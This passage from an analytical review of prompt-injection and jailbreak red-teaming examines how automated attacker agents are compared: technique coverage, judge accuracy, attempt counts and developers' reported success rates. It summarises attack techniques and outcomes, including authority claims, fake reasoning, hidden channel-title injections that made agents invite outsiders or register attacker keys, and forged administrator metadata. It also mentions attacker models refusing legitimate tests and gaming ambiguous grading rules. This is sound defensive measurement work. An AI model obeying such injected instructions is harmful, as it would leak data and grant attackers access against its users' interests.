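| AutoPI, sweep only | No | 26 | 54 | 24.4% |
| AutoPI, sweep and refinement | No | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, refining the stored attack | No | 20 | 35 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | Yes | 22 | 48 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | Yes | 21 | 38 | 84.1% |

AutoPI's widest search covered 31 techniques and succeeded in 42.9% of scenarios, while Climbing the Hill covered 21 and succeeded in 84.1%. The success rates were measured with the adaptive attackers limited to the computing budget of AutoPI's widest search, training included. The technique counts come from longer runs, in which PIMiner and Climbing the Hill had up to 100 attempts per scenario.

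Climbing the Hill achieved its high success rate by repeating the same kinds of argument. More than 99% of its successful injections claimed authority, and 95% argued that the target had an obligation to act. Scenario framing appeared in only one of its successful injections and one of PIMiner's, but in 16 of AutoPI's. AutoPI shows the same trade-off between success rate and variety. With 529 attempts, refining the stored attack broke 67.0% of scenarios, far more than the sweep with refinement, but it found all 20 of its techniques within the first 100 attempts. The sweep had found 24 techniques after 100 attempts and kept finding new ones.

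Climbing the Hill is clearly the better choice for estimating how often a determined attacker would succeed. AutoPI's wider collection should be more useful to a developer who wants to know what to repair. Nobody has yet trained a model on that collection to see whether doing so produces a better defence.

### How much of AutoPI's lead is real

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique, so comparing the total number of techniques can mislead. Damianakis and Psounis drew random samples of equal size from each attacker's successes and averaged the number of techniques in them. They used samples of 98, the number of scenarios that the stored attack breaks, then repeated the comparison without those scenarios, using samples of 132.

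| Attacker | Techniques in all successes | In 98 successes | In 132 successes, without the easy scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep and refinement | 31 | 22.9 | 26.0 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| AutoDojo's attacker | 21 | 18.9 | 20.5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 | 17.1 |

In samples of 98 successes, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. Many of AutoPI's techniques rarely succeeded, and one that appears only once in its roughly 400 successes has about a one in four chance of being in such a sample. The stored attack also accounts for about a quarter of AutoPI's successes, so the lead grows when the samples leave out the easy scenarios.

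The order reversed on IPIArena. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner used 16.9 different techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8. PIMiner combined about five techniques in each injection, compared with fewer than two for AutoPI, so a small sample favours an attacker that puts many techniques into each injection. PIMiner also led in samples of eight on AgentDojo, where AutoPI needed about 60 successes to overtake it.

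Combining techniques also makes it harder to tell which technique worked. If an injection claims authority, switches language and adds an emotional appeal, all three get credit for its success, even if the claim of authority would have succeeded alone. A tester could check by removing one element at a time and resending the injection.

A failure doesn't prove much about a technique either. Fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeals never succeeded for AutoPI's widest search, though it tried every technique on the list in more than 500 scenarios that it failed to break. All three techniques appeared in successful injections from other attackers, so Qwen3.6-35B is vulnerable to them unless they contributed nothing to those injections. Together, AutoPI and its three rivals succeeded at least once with each of the 34 techniques.

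#### Searching and scoring with the same list

AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas, and its coverage score counts PIAtlas entries, which gives it an advantage over attackers that have never seen the list. To reduce this advantage, Damianakis and Psounis counted the techniques found in each successful text rather than those the attacker intended. They had Claude Opus 5.5 label each text three times without telling it which attacker wrote the text, and they counted a technique if at least two of the labels agreed. Of the sweep's successful injections, 73% showed the sub-technique that AutoPI had meant to use.

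This keeps AutoPI from getting credit for techniques that it only attempted, but AutoPI still has the advantage of writing from definitions that the labelling model also reads. As a check that doesn't use the taxonomy, Damianakis and Psounis turned the injections into vectors with two encoders and measured how far apart they were. On the samples of 98, AutoPI was slightly ahead of PIMiner with one encoder (0.47 to 0.45) and behind it with the other. Without the easy scenarios, AutoPI led with both.

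That is modest support for AutoPI, because Wen and colleagues showed that attackers can raise this kind of score with irrelevant text. A stronger check would classify all the injections using a taxonomy that wasn't used to write them, such as the one by Inie and colleagues. AutoPI has so far been run with only one taxonomy.

#### Six successes against Claude Haiku 5.5

On Claude Haiku 5.5, *AutoPI* reports 20% to 50% higher ASR than the other adaptive attackers and 25% to 400% higher coverage of classes, but these percentages come from small counts. AutoPI broke six of 97 scenarios, while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke five each. AutoDojo's attacker ran on 57 of the scenarios and broke four of them, while AutoPI broke six of the same 57. The 400% figure comes from comparing AutoPI's five classes with one for AutoDojo's attacker, whose four successes all used the same text.

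The stored attack alone had broken four scenarios, so AutoPI's search added two. AutoPI also had up to 529 attempts per scenario, compared with 100 for Climbing the Hill and 30 for AutoDojo's attacker, and the researchers didn't equalise costs on this target. One more success for any rival could change the ranking. The target was so robust that all four attackers failed in more than nine-tenths of the scenarios they tried, which leaves too few successes to measure coverage.

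### Counting consequences and places

PIAtlas leaves out the insertion point and the harm, two of the things a company most needs to know. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), by several of the researchers behind PI-Hunter, includes both. Its agent counts each distinct combination of a consequence, an injection method and an environment (the place where the attacker plants the text) as one vulnerability. For example, an unauthorised email triggered by a fake action item in a calendar would count once, however many wordings achieve it.

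ASPIRE reads the specifications of the target's tools and draws a graph of the routes that hostile text could take. A route starts in a place such as a calendar, passes through the tool that reads it and the model's planning, and ends in an action. Two language-model "experts" then propose tests. The Explore expert looks for consequences that ASPIRE hasn't yet achieved and routes it has hardly tried. The Exploit expert completes attacks that got part of the way and repeats successful ones in other places. After each test, ASPIRE updates the graph, which also records where failed attacks stopped.

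He and colleagues ran ASPIRE in the simulated environments of two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn. The attacker and the target both used Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Experts in use | Distinct vulnerabilities | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 81 | 40.0% |
| Exploit only | 24 | 45.5% |
| Both | 96 | 52.4% |

The Exploit expert alone had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the Explore expert but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities, so choosing between them by ASR would have meant choosing the one that found fewer. Part of the gap is due to the design, because the Exploit expert working alone could use only the candidates that ASPIRE had identified before its first test. Running both experts may also have meant running more tests, since each proposes up to eight per round.

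ASPIRE's success rate isn't comparable with AutoPI's, because He and colleagues define ASR as the share of individual tests that succeed, not the share of scenarios. ASPIRE also writes the user's request, which most attackers can't change. For example, it can have the user ask the target to review a calendar and handle any follow-ups. Open-ended requests like this made attacks easier in Ma and colleagues' tests. Three other attackers, which could change only the injected text, had success rates of at most 0.7% against the same model. The contrast shows how much the user's request matters, but it doesn't show that ASPIRE writes better injections.

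The freedom does help ASPIRE find weaknesses that a fixed benchmark would miss. In a Slack workspace with no messages, ASPIRE put an injection in a channel title, and the target invited outsiders to the workspace. In a GitHub scenario, it got the target to register an attacker's access key, which would have given the attacker lasting access to private repositories.

#### Which tools go in the denominator

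The 96 vulnerabilities can't be expressed as a fraction of the attack space because it has no fixed size. The successful tests included 43 consequences, 6 methods and 40 environments, which could in principle form 10,320 combinations. Most of these are probably impossible or pointless, and ASPIRE can add new consequences as it runs.

He and colleagues report headline coverage of 98.4% of tools and 100% of environments. The tool figure counts only tools that read outside content, and ASPIRE's successful attacks used 60 of those 61. ASPIRE did much less well on tools that change something, such as those that send money or delete files.

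| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that read content | 37 of 37 | 23 of 24 | 60 of 61 (98.4%) |
| Tools that act | 25 of 27 | 27 of 63 | 52 of 90 (57.8%) |
| Environments | 13 of 13 | 14 of 14 | 27 of 27 (100%) |

A company would care more about the middle row, because it covers the tools that do the damage. ASPIRE got the AgentDyn shopping agent to misuse only 7 of its 23 action tools. He and colleagues attribute the gap to tasks in which an agent must complete several steps before it can use a tool. The other 16 tools may be safe, or just hard for ASPIRE to reach. The total of 27 in the environments row doesn't match the 40 environments among the successes, so the two counts must divide the environments differently.

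Results with defences show that even the 52 action tools are an undercount.

| Defence | ASR on AgentDojo | Distinct vulnerabilities | Action tools misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 96 | 52 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 89 | 58 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 78 | 52 |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 84 | 50 |

With Spotlighting in place, ASPIRE misused at least six action tools that it had failed to misuse on the undefended target. He et al. suggest that Spotlighting's markers may help a model pick out the injected text, or that clear refusals may steer the search towards better attacks. If the second explanation is right, the undefended target also had those weaknesses and the first search missed them.

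The defences also rank differently by the two measures. PIGuard lowers the attack success rate most, while MELON removes the most vulnerabilities but barely changes the attack success rate on AgentDojo. All six injection methods still worked under every defence.

#### How evenly the successes are spread

Coverage gives a category full credit after one success, so it can't distinguish an agent that explores a category from one that got lucky there once. He and colleagues therefore also measure evenness with normalised Shannon entropy:

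*H* = −(Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) / ln *K*

Here *K* is the number of categories and *p*ᵢ is the share of discovered vulnerabilities in category *i*. The result is 1 when the vulnerabilities are spread equally across the categories and 0 when they are all in one. If there are two categories and an agent's discoveries are split 99 to 1 between them, its coverage is 100% but its entropy is only 0.08.

By this measure, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite varied their attack methods almost equally, scoring 0.775 and 0.768. For variety in the consequences they achieved, they scored 0.903 and 0.593. The smaller model had converged on a narrow set of harms but still varied how it caused them. A tester who measured only the variety of methods would have missed this form of mode collapse.

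### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Without a complete list, a tester can still estimate how likely the agent is to find something new if it continues. The method dates from the Second World War, when Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it for codebreaking. In a sample of *n* successes that each show one technique, let *f*₁ be the number of techniques that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will show an unseen technique is

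*P*(new) ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Suppose the company's attacker agent has 200 successes, and four of them each show a technique that appears in none of the others. The estimate is 4/200, or 2%, because each of those four techniques would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199 successes.

A 2% chance per success isn't negligible. If it stayed constant, the next 50 successes would have a 64% chance of including at least one new technique (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The estimate doesn't give the number of unseen techniques or the damage they could do.

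Above all, the estimate applies only to that agent. If an attacker has used only one trick and succeeded with it 200 times, *f*₁ is zero and so is the estimate, even if the assistant has dozens of other weaknesses. The estimate would be accurate for this attacker's next attempt, but a different attacker might find something new on its first.

Marcel Böhme brought this reasoning to software testing in *STADS* (2018). He treated a fuzzer's inputs as samples and the program behaviours they trigger, such as reaching a new branch of the code, as species a biologist might discover. A tester can then estimate the chance that the next input will trigger a new behaviour, and use that estimate to decide whether to stop. Böhme has since co-written VeriGrey, a fuzzer for AI agents that uses the sequence of tools a target calls as feedback. VeriGrey was one of the three attackers that He and colleagues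 compared with ASPIRE.

Good–Turing assumes that the sampling process stays the same, but an agent that learns changes how it samples. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for fuzzers without feedback substantially underestimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer learns from its results, because the fuzzer's chance of reaching a given bug rises over time. They call this adaptive bias. An attacker agent that remembers its successes could have the same problem, so the company should treat its 2% as a rough figure that may well be too low.

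AutoPI first tries the techniques its developers thought most promising and leaves most obfuscation until near the end, so its early successes aren't a fair sample of its later ones. A tester who wanted to use Good–Turing could randomize the order.

Comparing two attackers gives another estimate, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. AutoPI's widest search succeeded with 31 techniques, and its three rivals together succeeded with 28, with 25 techniques common to both. AutoPI therefore found 25/28, or 89%, of what the others found. If the two searches were independent, AutoPI would also have found about 89% of all the techniques that work, so the total would be 31 × 28/25, or about 35. The true total on this list is 34.

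The close match is partly luck. But the calculation doesn't need a list, so a company could apply it to the tools that two agents misused. The agents would have to search in quite different ways, because if both favour the same easy targets, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

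## When an attack counts as successful

Every coverage figure and attack success rate (ASR) depends on how the judge decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose a hostile email leads the company assistant to attach the confidential file to a message for an outsider, but the assistant saves the message as a draft instead of sending it. A program that checks the sent mail would record a failure. A language model that reads the transcript might record a success, because the assistant did almost everything the attacker wanted. The company would want to know about the weakness whichever result was recorded.

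### Programs, models and people as judges

| Judge | Typical false success | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| A program that checks the environment | A harmless action that happens to match the rule | Harm that the rule doesn't describe |
| A language model that grades the transcript | A response that sounds harmful but helps nobody | Harmful content that follows a refusal or disclaimer |
| A person who reviews the transcript | A convincing answer on a subject the reviewer doesn't know well | A success among thousands of transcripts that nobody had time to read |

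After each run, AgentDojo uses a program to check whether the state of the simulated bank, mailbox or workspace matches the attacker's goal. This takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it detects only the forms of success that the programmer anticipated. For example, a program that checks for an attachment will miss the theft if the assistant pastes the confidential text into the body of a message.

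IPIArena uses both programs and a model to judge whether an attack succeeded. According to *AutoPI*, each scenario has up to four criteria, and an attack has to meet all of them. A program checks the tool call, while the model mostly judges whether the target hid the injection and the harmful action from the user. An injection that makes the target send out a file and then mention it to the user could therefore succeed by AgentDojo's standard but fail by IPIArena's.

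People can weigh context that a rule leaves out, so developers often use them to check the other judges. When OpenAI replayed a collection of human-written injections on GPT-5.6, its grader recorded one success. Wallace and colleagues report that people inspected this result and found it was a grading error, and they put the model's robustness to the collection at 100%. The correction is sensible, but reviewers who check only the recorded successes can only lower the ASR, so they also need to read a sample of the failures.

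Human reviewers can also disagree about what counts as harm. SecurityWeek reported on a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the dispute still matters because a judge that counts any answer about a forbidden subject as a success will include many that give a criminal no useful help.

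### How often model judges are wrong

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automated judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 responses. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were general chat models instructed to grade. The comparison measures precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of attacks the judge labelled successful that the human majority also labelled successful. *Recall* is the share of attacks the human majority labelled successful that the judge also labelled successful.

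The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed very little but raised some false alarms. The chat models had similar or better precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06. The ASR that a judge reports follows from these two numbers:

reported ASR = true ASR × recall / precision

Suppose people would call 40 out of 100 responses harmful, and each judge is as accurate as it was in the study.

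| Judge | Harmful responses it finds | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 39 | 47% |
| Chat model with the highest recall | 26 | 28–32%, depending on its precision |
| Chat model with the lowest recall | 2 | 3% |

False alarms inflate the ASR more when the target model is robust. In this example, the classifier wrongly flags eight of the 60 harmless responses, or about 13%. If a more robust model gave only two harmful responses in 100 and the classifier still flagged 13% of the harmless ones, the measured ASR would be about 15%, and about 13 of those 15 successes would be false alarms. The classifier's precision on a weak model is therefore not a reliable estimate of its precision on a robust one.

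The chat models were also easy to mislead. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer reversed their verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. A single sentence of refusal at the beginning accounted for much of this. This matters even when nobody is trying to fool the judge, because a target may open with a refusal or a warning and then comply.

Some model judges do much better. *RedDarwin* (2026) presents an attacker that evolves its jailbreak techniques. Its judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Two people then labeled 100 of these responses and agreed with the judge on 95% and 96% of them. The judge counted slightly more responses as successes than either person did. Because the quality of model judges varies so much, a study needs to check its own judge against human labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends publishing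 precision and recall for this reason.

### How the judge changes the ranking

Because a judge's error rate varies with the attack and the target, its rankings can be wrong as well as its percentages. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which two judges graded one jailbreak against two older Claude models. A rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so which model looked safer depended on the judge. In another of the paper's examples, a string-matching judge gave the PAP-top5 jailbreak an ASR of zero on every model, while a different judge gave it up to 43% on GPT models.

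Judge errors can also change how attacks rank. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined best-of-*N*, an attack that sends many variations of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any of the responses. Each extra response is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one in a set of 100 harmless responses 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In one comparison, best-of-*N* had the highest reported ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack.

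*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If only 40% of flagged responses are real successes, a single one is weak evidence, but the chance that at least one in five is real would be 92% (1 − 0.6⁵), again assuming independent errors. A judge that misreads one answer will probably misread similar answers, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

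An attacker agent that learns from the judge makes the problem worse. Best-of-*N* finds the judge's errors by chance, but an agent that revises its attacks to raise the judge's score can find them systematically. Guiding the search with one judge and counting successes with another would reduce this effect.

### Successes that should not count

Even a judge that applies its rule perfectly can record a success that means little, for example when the attacker changes something no real attacker could change, such as how the target's search tool works. GPT-Red uses validity checks to rule this out.

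The checks also have to ensure that the user's task can still be done. GPT-Red can attack through images, for instance by replacing a scanned financial document with its own version. The replacement must keep the facts and figures that the user asked about. Otherwise, GPT-Red could make the target fail its task just by deleting that information, which would not be prompt injection.

An attack can also count as successful because a rule is ambiguous. In one of OpenAI's training scenarios, the system prompt told the target to keep a PIN and a password secret and never to output "Unicode emojis, symbols, or pictograms". The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted any answer in Chinese as a violation, even if it revealed neither secret, though the rule was presumably meant to keep out emojis. Wallace and colleagues say their attacker models commonly exploit such edge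 cases.

Checking what the attacker edited wouldn't catch this, because any user can ask for a reply in Chinese. The problem is the rule for counting an attack as successful. A test of the company assistant could have the same problem if the tester's program searched outgoing mail for the word "confidential". An attacker agent could then succeed by getting the assistant to send a harmless message with the company's standard confidentiality notice at the bottom. A much better test would put a random string in the protected file and search for that string.

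Other cases are harder to classify. One system prompt required valid JSON, and the attacker asked for an object with at least 50 nested levels so that the target would mismatch the brackets. Invalid JSON breaks the developer's rule and could crash the software that reads it. But it doesn't give the attacker control of anything, so a tester counting hijacked assistants should exclude this case.

OpenAI keeps attacks that exploit ambiguity as one of its tests of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and grading noise sometimes prevent any model from scoring 100%, so some of the remaining failures may not be weaknesses.

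An attack can also fail because the target is unable to carry out the attacker's goal, even when it tries. To estimate the highest possible attack success rate, *AutoPI* gave each goal to the target directly, as if the user had asked for it, and ran it 50 times. If the target never completed the task, a failed injection with that goal doesn't show that the target resisted the attack.

### Why a success rate needs a number of attempts

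The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives the ASR only if every scenario has the same probability *p*. When scenarios differ, the expected share that break is the average of the formula over all *n* scenarios:

ASR(*k*) = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*]

Suppose one version of the company assistant has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt in every scenario, while another has a 20% chance in one scenario out of ten and never fails in the others. A tester who makes one attempt per scenario would expect an ASR of 2% for both.

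| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario has a 2% chance | One in ten has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 20 | 33% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

After 100 attempts, the first assistant has failed in almost every scenario, while the second has failed only in those where it was vulnerable from the start. The two assistants also need different fixes. The second assistant's developer can look for what those scenarios have in common, such as a tool that reads calendar invitations. The first assistant's failures have no such pattern, so its developer would have to improve the model or restrict what the assistant can do in general.

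Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 lie between the two. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (2025) gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the later figures would be about 38% and 99%. The measured rate is fairly close to this after ten attempts but far lower after 100. Some scenarios must be much harder to break than others, or the later attempts must have added little new.

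Attempts also differ in how much computing they use. *AutoPI* estimates that one PIMiner attempt uses about 14 GPU-seconds, because its attacker writes around ten thousand tokens, while one AutoPI attempt uses 0.6. An attacker that does better on the first attempt can therefore do worse when both use the same amount of computing. On its first attempt against Qwen3.6-35B, PIMiner broke 31.9% of AgentDojo scenarios, about three times as many as the stored attack that AutoPI starts with. But with the same amount of computing, AutoPI could refine the stored attack over 601 attempts, compared with 32 for PIMiner, and it broke more scenarios in the end.

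Computing cost is the more useful basis for comparison for a company that pays for its own tests. An outside attacker might care more about the number of attempts, since each failed email is another chance to be noticed. Few attackers could send an employee 601 suspicious emails without attracting attention.

### What developers report

Anthropic has published results by number of attempts for several models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's February 2026 system card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives those for Claude Opus 5.

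| Model | Test | First attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | – | 2.0% after 15 |

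The tests differ, so the table doesn't measure progress from one model to the next. It does show that a single figure can be misleading, because Opus 4.6 appears completely resistant to prompt injection in one row and fails more often than not in another.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) says the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. *AutoPI* cites this card and Google's report on Gemini 4 to support stating how many attempts the attacker was allowed for each reported figure.

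The number of attempts allowed doesn't show whether the attacker learned anything between them. According to *AutoPI*, Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the public competition behind IPIArena. The 15 attempts against Opus 5 may therefore have been 15 stored attacks, which is a much weaker test than 15 steps of a search.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI report that GPT-Red's attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in scenarios from the same competition. They describe this as an average across attempts, although elsewhere in their paper ASR means the share of scenarios with at least one success. An average of 4% per attempt could mean that the assistant eventually fails in almost every scenario, or that it fails in only a few. GPT-Red could also query the target while preparing its attacks, so one submitted attack may be the result of many trials.

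### The Llama Scout study

The security company Dreadnode reports an attack success rate (ASR) of about 85% against Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, by Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, describes an agent that is given a task in plain language, chooses the attacks, runs them and writes up the results. The Llama Scout study used three of the agent's more than 45 attack strategies: Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a similar method called Graph of Attacks with Pruning, and Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates. The agent combined these with up to four ways of disguising a request, such as role-play or encoding. It ran 674 attacks covering 68 harmful goals in about three hours.

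The paper gives no formula for the 85%, so what it measures is unclear. The closest match is the number of "findings", 573 out of 674 attacks (85.0%). The paper also sorts the attacks by outcome, into 401 jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals.

| Judge's score | Severity | Attacks | Likely outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Critical | 232 | Jailbreak or partial |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | High | 141 | Jailbreak or partial |
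| 0.5 to 0.7 | Medium | 48 | Jailbreak or partial |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Low | 152 | Refusal |
| Below 0.3 | Not a finding | 101 | Refusal |

The first three rows add up to 421, the combined number of jailbreaks and partial successes. The last two add up to 253, the number of refusals. If this reading is right, the 85% includes 152 attacks that the same paper lists as refusals, and only 59.5% of attacks were full jailbreaks.

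The 85% might instead be the share of goals that the agent achieved at least once, since 58 out of 68 is also 85%. In that case, the number of tries matters a lot, and the study included 7,727 trials, or about 114 per goal. The rates for the individual strategies, 96% for TAP and 100% for each of the other two, don't settle the question. No average of them could be as low as 85%, so they must measure something else or cover only some of the attacks.

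Kimi-k2-instruct was both the attacker and the judge. Dheekonda explained this in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* by saying that models with stronger safety training refuse to write attacks on sensitive subjects. This is a good reason to use Kimi as the attacker, but a different model could have judged the results. If Kimi tends to rate vague answers as dangerous, the search will favour attacks that produce vague answers, and the final count will include those attacks as successes.

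Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can overestimate severity, for example by scoring a partly compliant answer with safety disclaimers as a full jailbreak. Their software lets people correct the judge's labels, but they don't report the judge's error rate in this study. Many of the successes are probably real, since the examples include a complete ransomware program. Another example with the maximum score is a job advertisement in gendered language, which counts as much towards the ASR as the ransomware.

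The study shows that an agent can set up and run hundreds of attacks in an afternoon without anyone writing code, but the 85% success rate is close to unusable as a measure of Llama Scout's robustness. Having a second model and a few people relabel a sample of the 674 responses would have taken little effort and made the result much more informative.

### From a simulated success to real harm

Most of these tests attack a model in a simulated environment. In a deployed product, a filter, a request for the user's approval or a limit on what a tool can do may still stop an injection that has taken over the model. Wallace and colleagues say their test of GPT-5.6 produces a higher attack success rate than real attacks would have because it leaves out such system-level protections. Anthropic also ran its agent tests of Opus 5.5 in coding and computer use without the additional safeguards it uses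 in production.

The benefit of these protections varies widely. For Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser software, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios.

*AutoPI* tested three system-level defences separately by replaying attacks that had already worked on the unprotected Qwen3.6-35B, using one successful injection for each of 351 scenarios. Only 7.7% of the injections worked again with Progent, 8.3% with ROPE and 2.6% with DRIFT. The defences also lowered the assistant's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. The attacker could not adapt to the defences, so the true risk is higher than these figures, possibly much higher.

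Attacks that succeed in simulation sometimes work on the real system too, as GPT-Red's attack on the office vending machine did. That attack included invented metadata identifying the sender as a trusted administrator. A company could test its assistant the same way, by developing attacks on a copy and then sending the best ones to the live product, with a worthless file in place of the confidential one. If the file reaches the outside address, the attack has got past all of the live product's safeguards.

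## What the agents miss and what a clean result shows

Suppose an attacker agent writes 300 emails to the company assistant, and the confidential file never leaves the company. The company can conclude that its assistant is secure only if five other things are true:

- The agent was at least as strong as the attackers the company worries about.
- The agent had the access and the goals that a real attacker would have.
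- The agent tried many kinds of attack.
- The judge would have noticed a success.
- Neither the assistant nor its attackers have changed since the test.

### What 300 failures rule out

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts.

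An attack success rate just under 1% would still be a serious problem, because at 1%, an attacker who sent another 300 emails would have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

The bound is weaker if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the agent sent 15 emails in each of 20 scenarios, and an assistant that resists the first email in a scenario always resists the other 14. The company then has 20 independent results instead of 300, and it can only conclude that no more than 14% of scenarios are vulnerable. The bound is also weaker if the judge misses successful attacks. If the judge detects only 65% of them, the 1% bound rises to 1.5%, and if it detects only 6%, the bound rises to about 17%.

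The biggest limitation is that *p* applies only to attacks sampled the way this agent samples them. If all 300 emails claimed to come from a manager, their failure is little evidence about whether fake reasoning or a poisoned calendar invitation would work. Coverage figures help reveal such gaps, but only for kinds of attack that somebody has already listed.

### Weak attackers, and attackers that refuse

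In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly attacks stop working as the target becomes more capable than the attacker. They ran four jailbreak methods, including PAIR and TAP, on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. In each pair, the attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

As a rough measure of capability, they used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For an attacker with score *a* and a target with score *t*, they defined the capability gap as

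*δ* = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The attack success rate (ASR) follows an S-shaped curve. For the median target, it is

logit(ASR) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. By this formula, it would succeed on about 31% of requests against a target with the same score, but on only 5% against a target that scored 85%. A much weaker attacker is therefore likely to produce a clean result even if the target has many weaknesses.

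The formula is a rough guide at best. It comes from jailbreaks of models that are now old, and four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that special training could make a model a far better attacker than its score suggests. GPT-Red seems to be an example, since it started as GPT-5.5 but outperformed it with the same number of queries.

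A company can check its agent more directly by running it on an assistant with a known weakness, such as one built on an older model. If the agent finds nothing there either, its failure to find attacks on the current assistant is very weak evidence that the assistant is secure.

An attacker can also fail because it refuses to attack. Panfilov and colleagues first had to remove their attackers' safety training by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. Dheekonda, who co-developed the agent in the Llama Scout study, told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses to set up legitimate tests. If the final report lists only successes, a category in which the agent refused to write attacks looks the same as one in which the target resisted them. Testers should therefore report the number of attacks actually sent in each category.

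Refusals can also distort the scoring. When Damianakis and Psounis had Claude label successful injections for *AutoPI*, the provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the calls, so they had to exclude about 10% of the scenarios that PIMiner had broken on AgentDojo from its coverage figures.

### Agents and people on the same scenarios

The best evidence on what people can do comes from the public competition behind IPIArena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

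The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, people broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. A random sample of 300 attempts on Opus 4.5 would have a 22% chance of containing no successes (0.995³⁰⁰).

Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants weren't running out of attacks that worked, partly because they could reuse them. One template, which told the model that it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant submitted all 63 attacks built on it, so several models might have looked safer in a competition without this person.

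Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies, and fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. The competition took place in the last quarter of 2025, several months before Ye and colleagues published their paper on fake reasoning. So people were using the technique earlier than the two research papers suggest, which weakens the case for calling it new in 2026.

OpenAI later rebuilt the competition's scenarios and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote an attack without querying the target, and much better when it could query the target.

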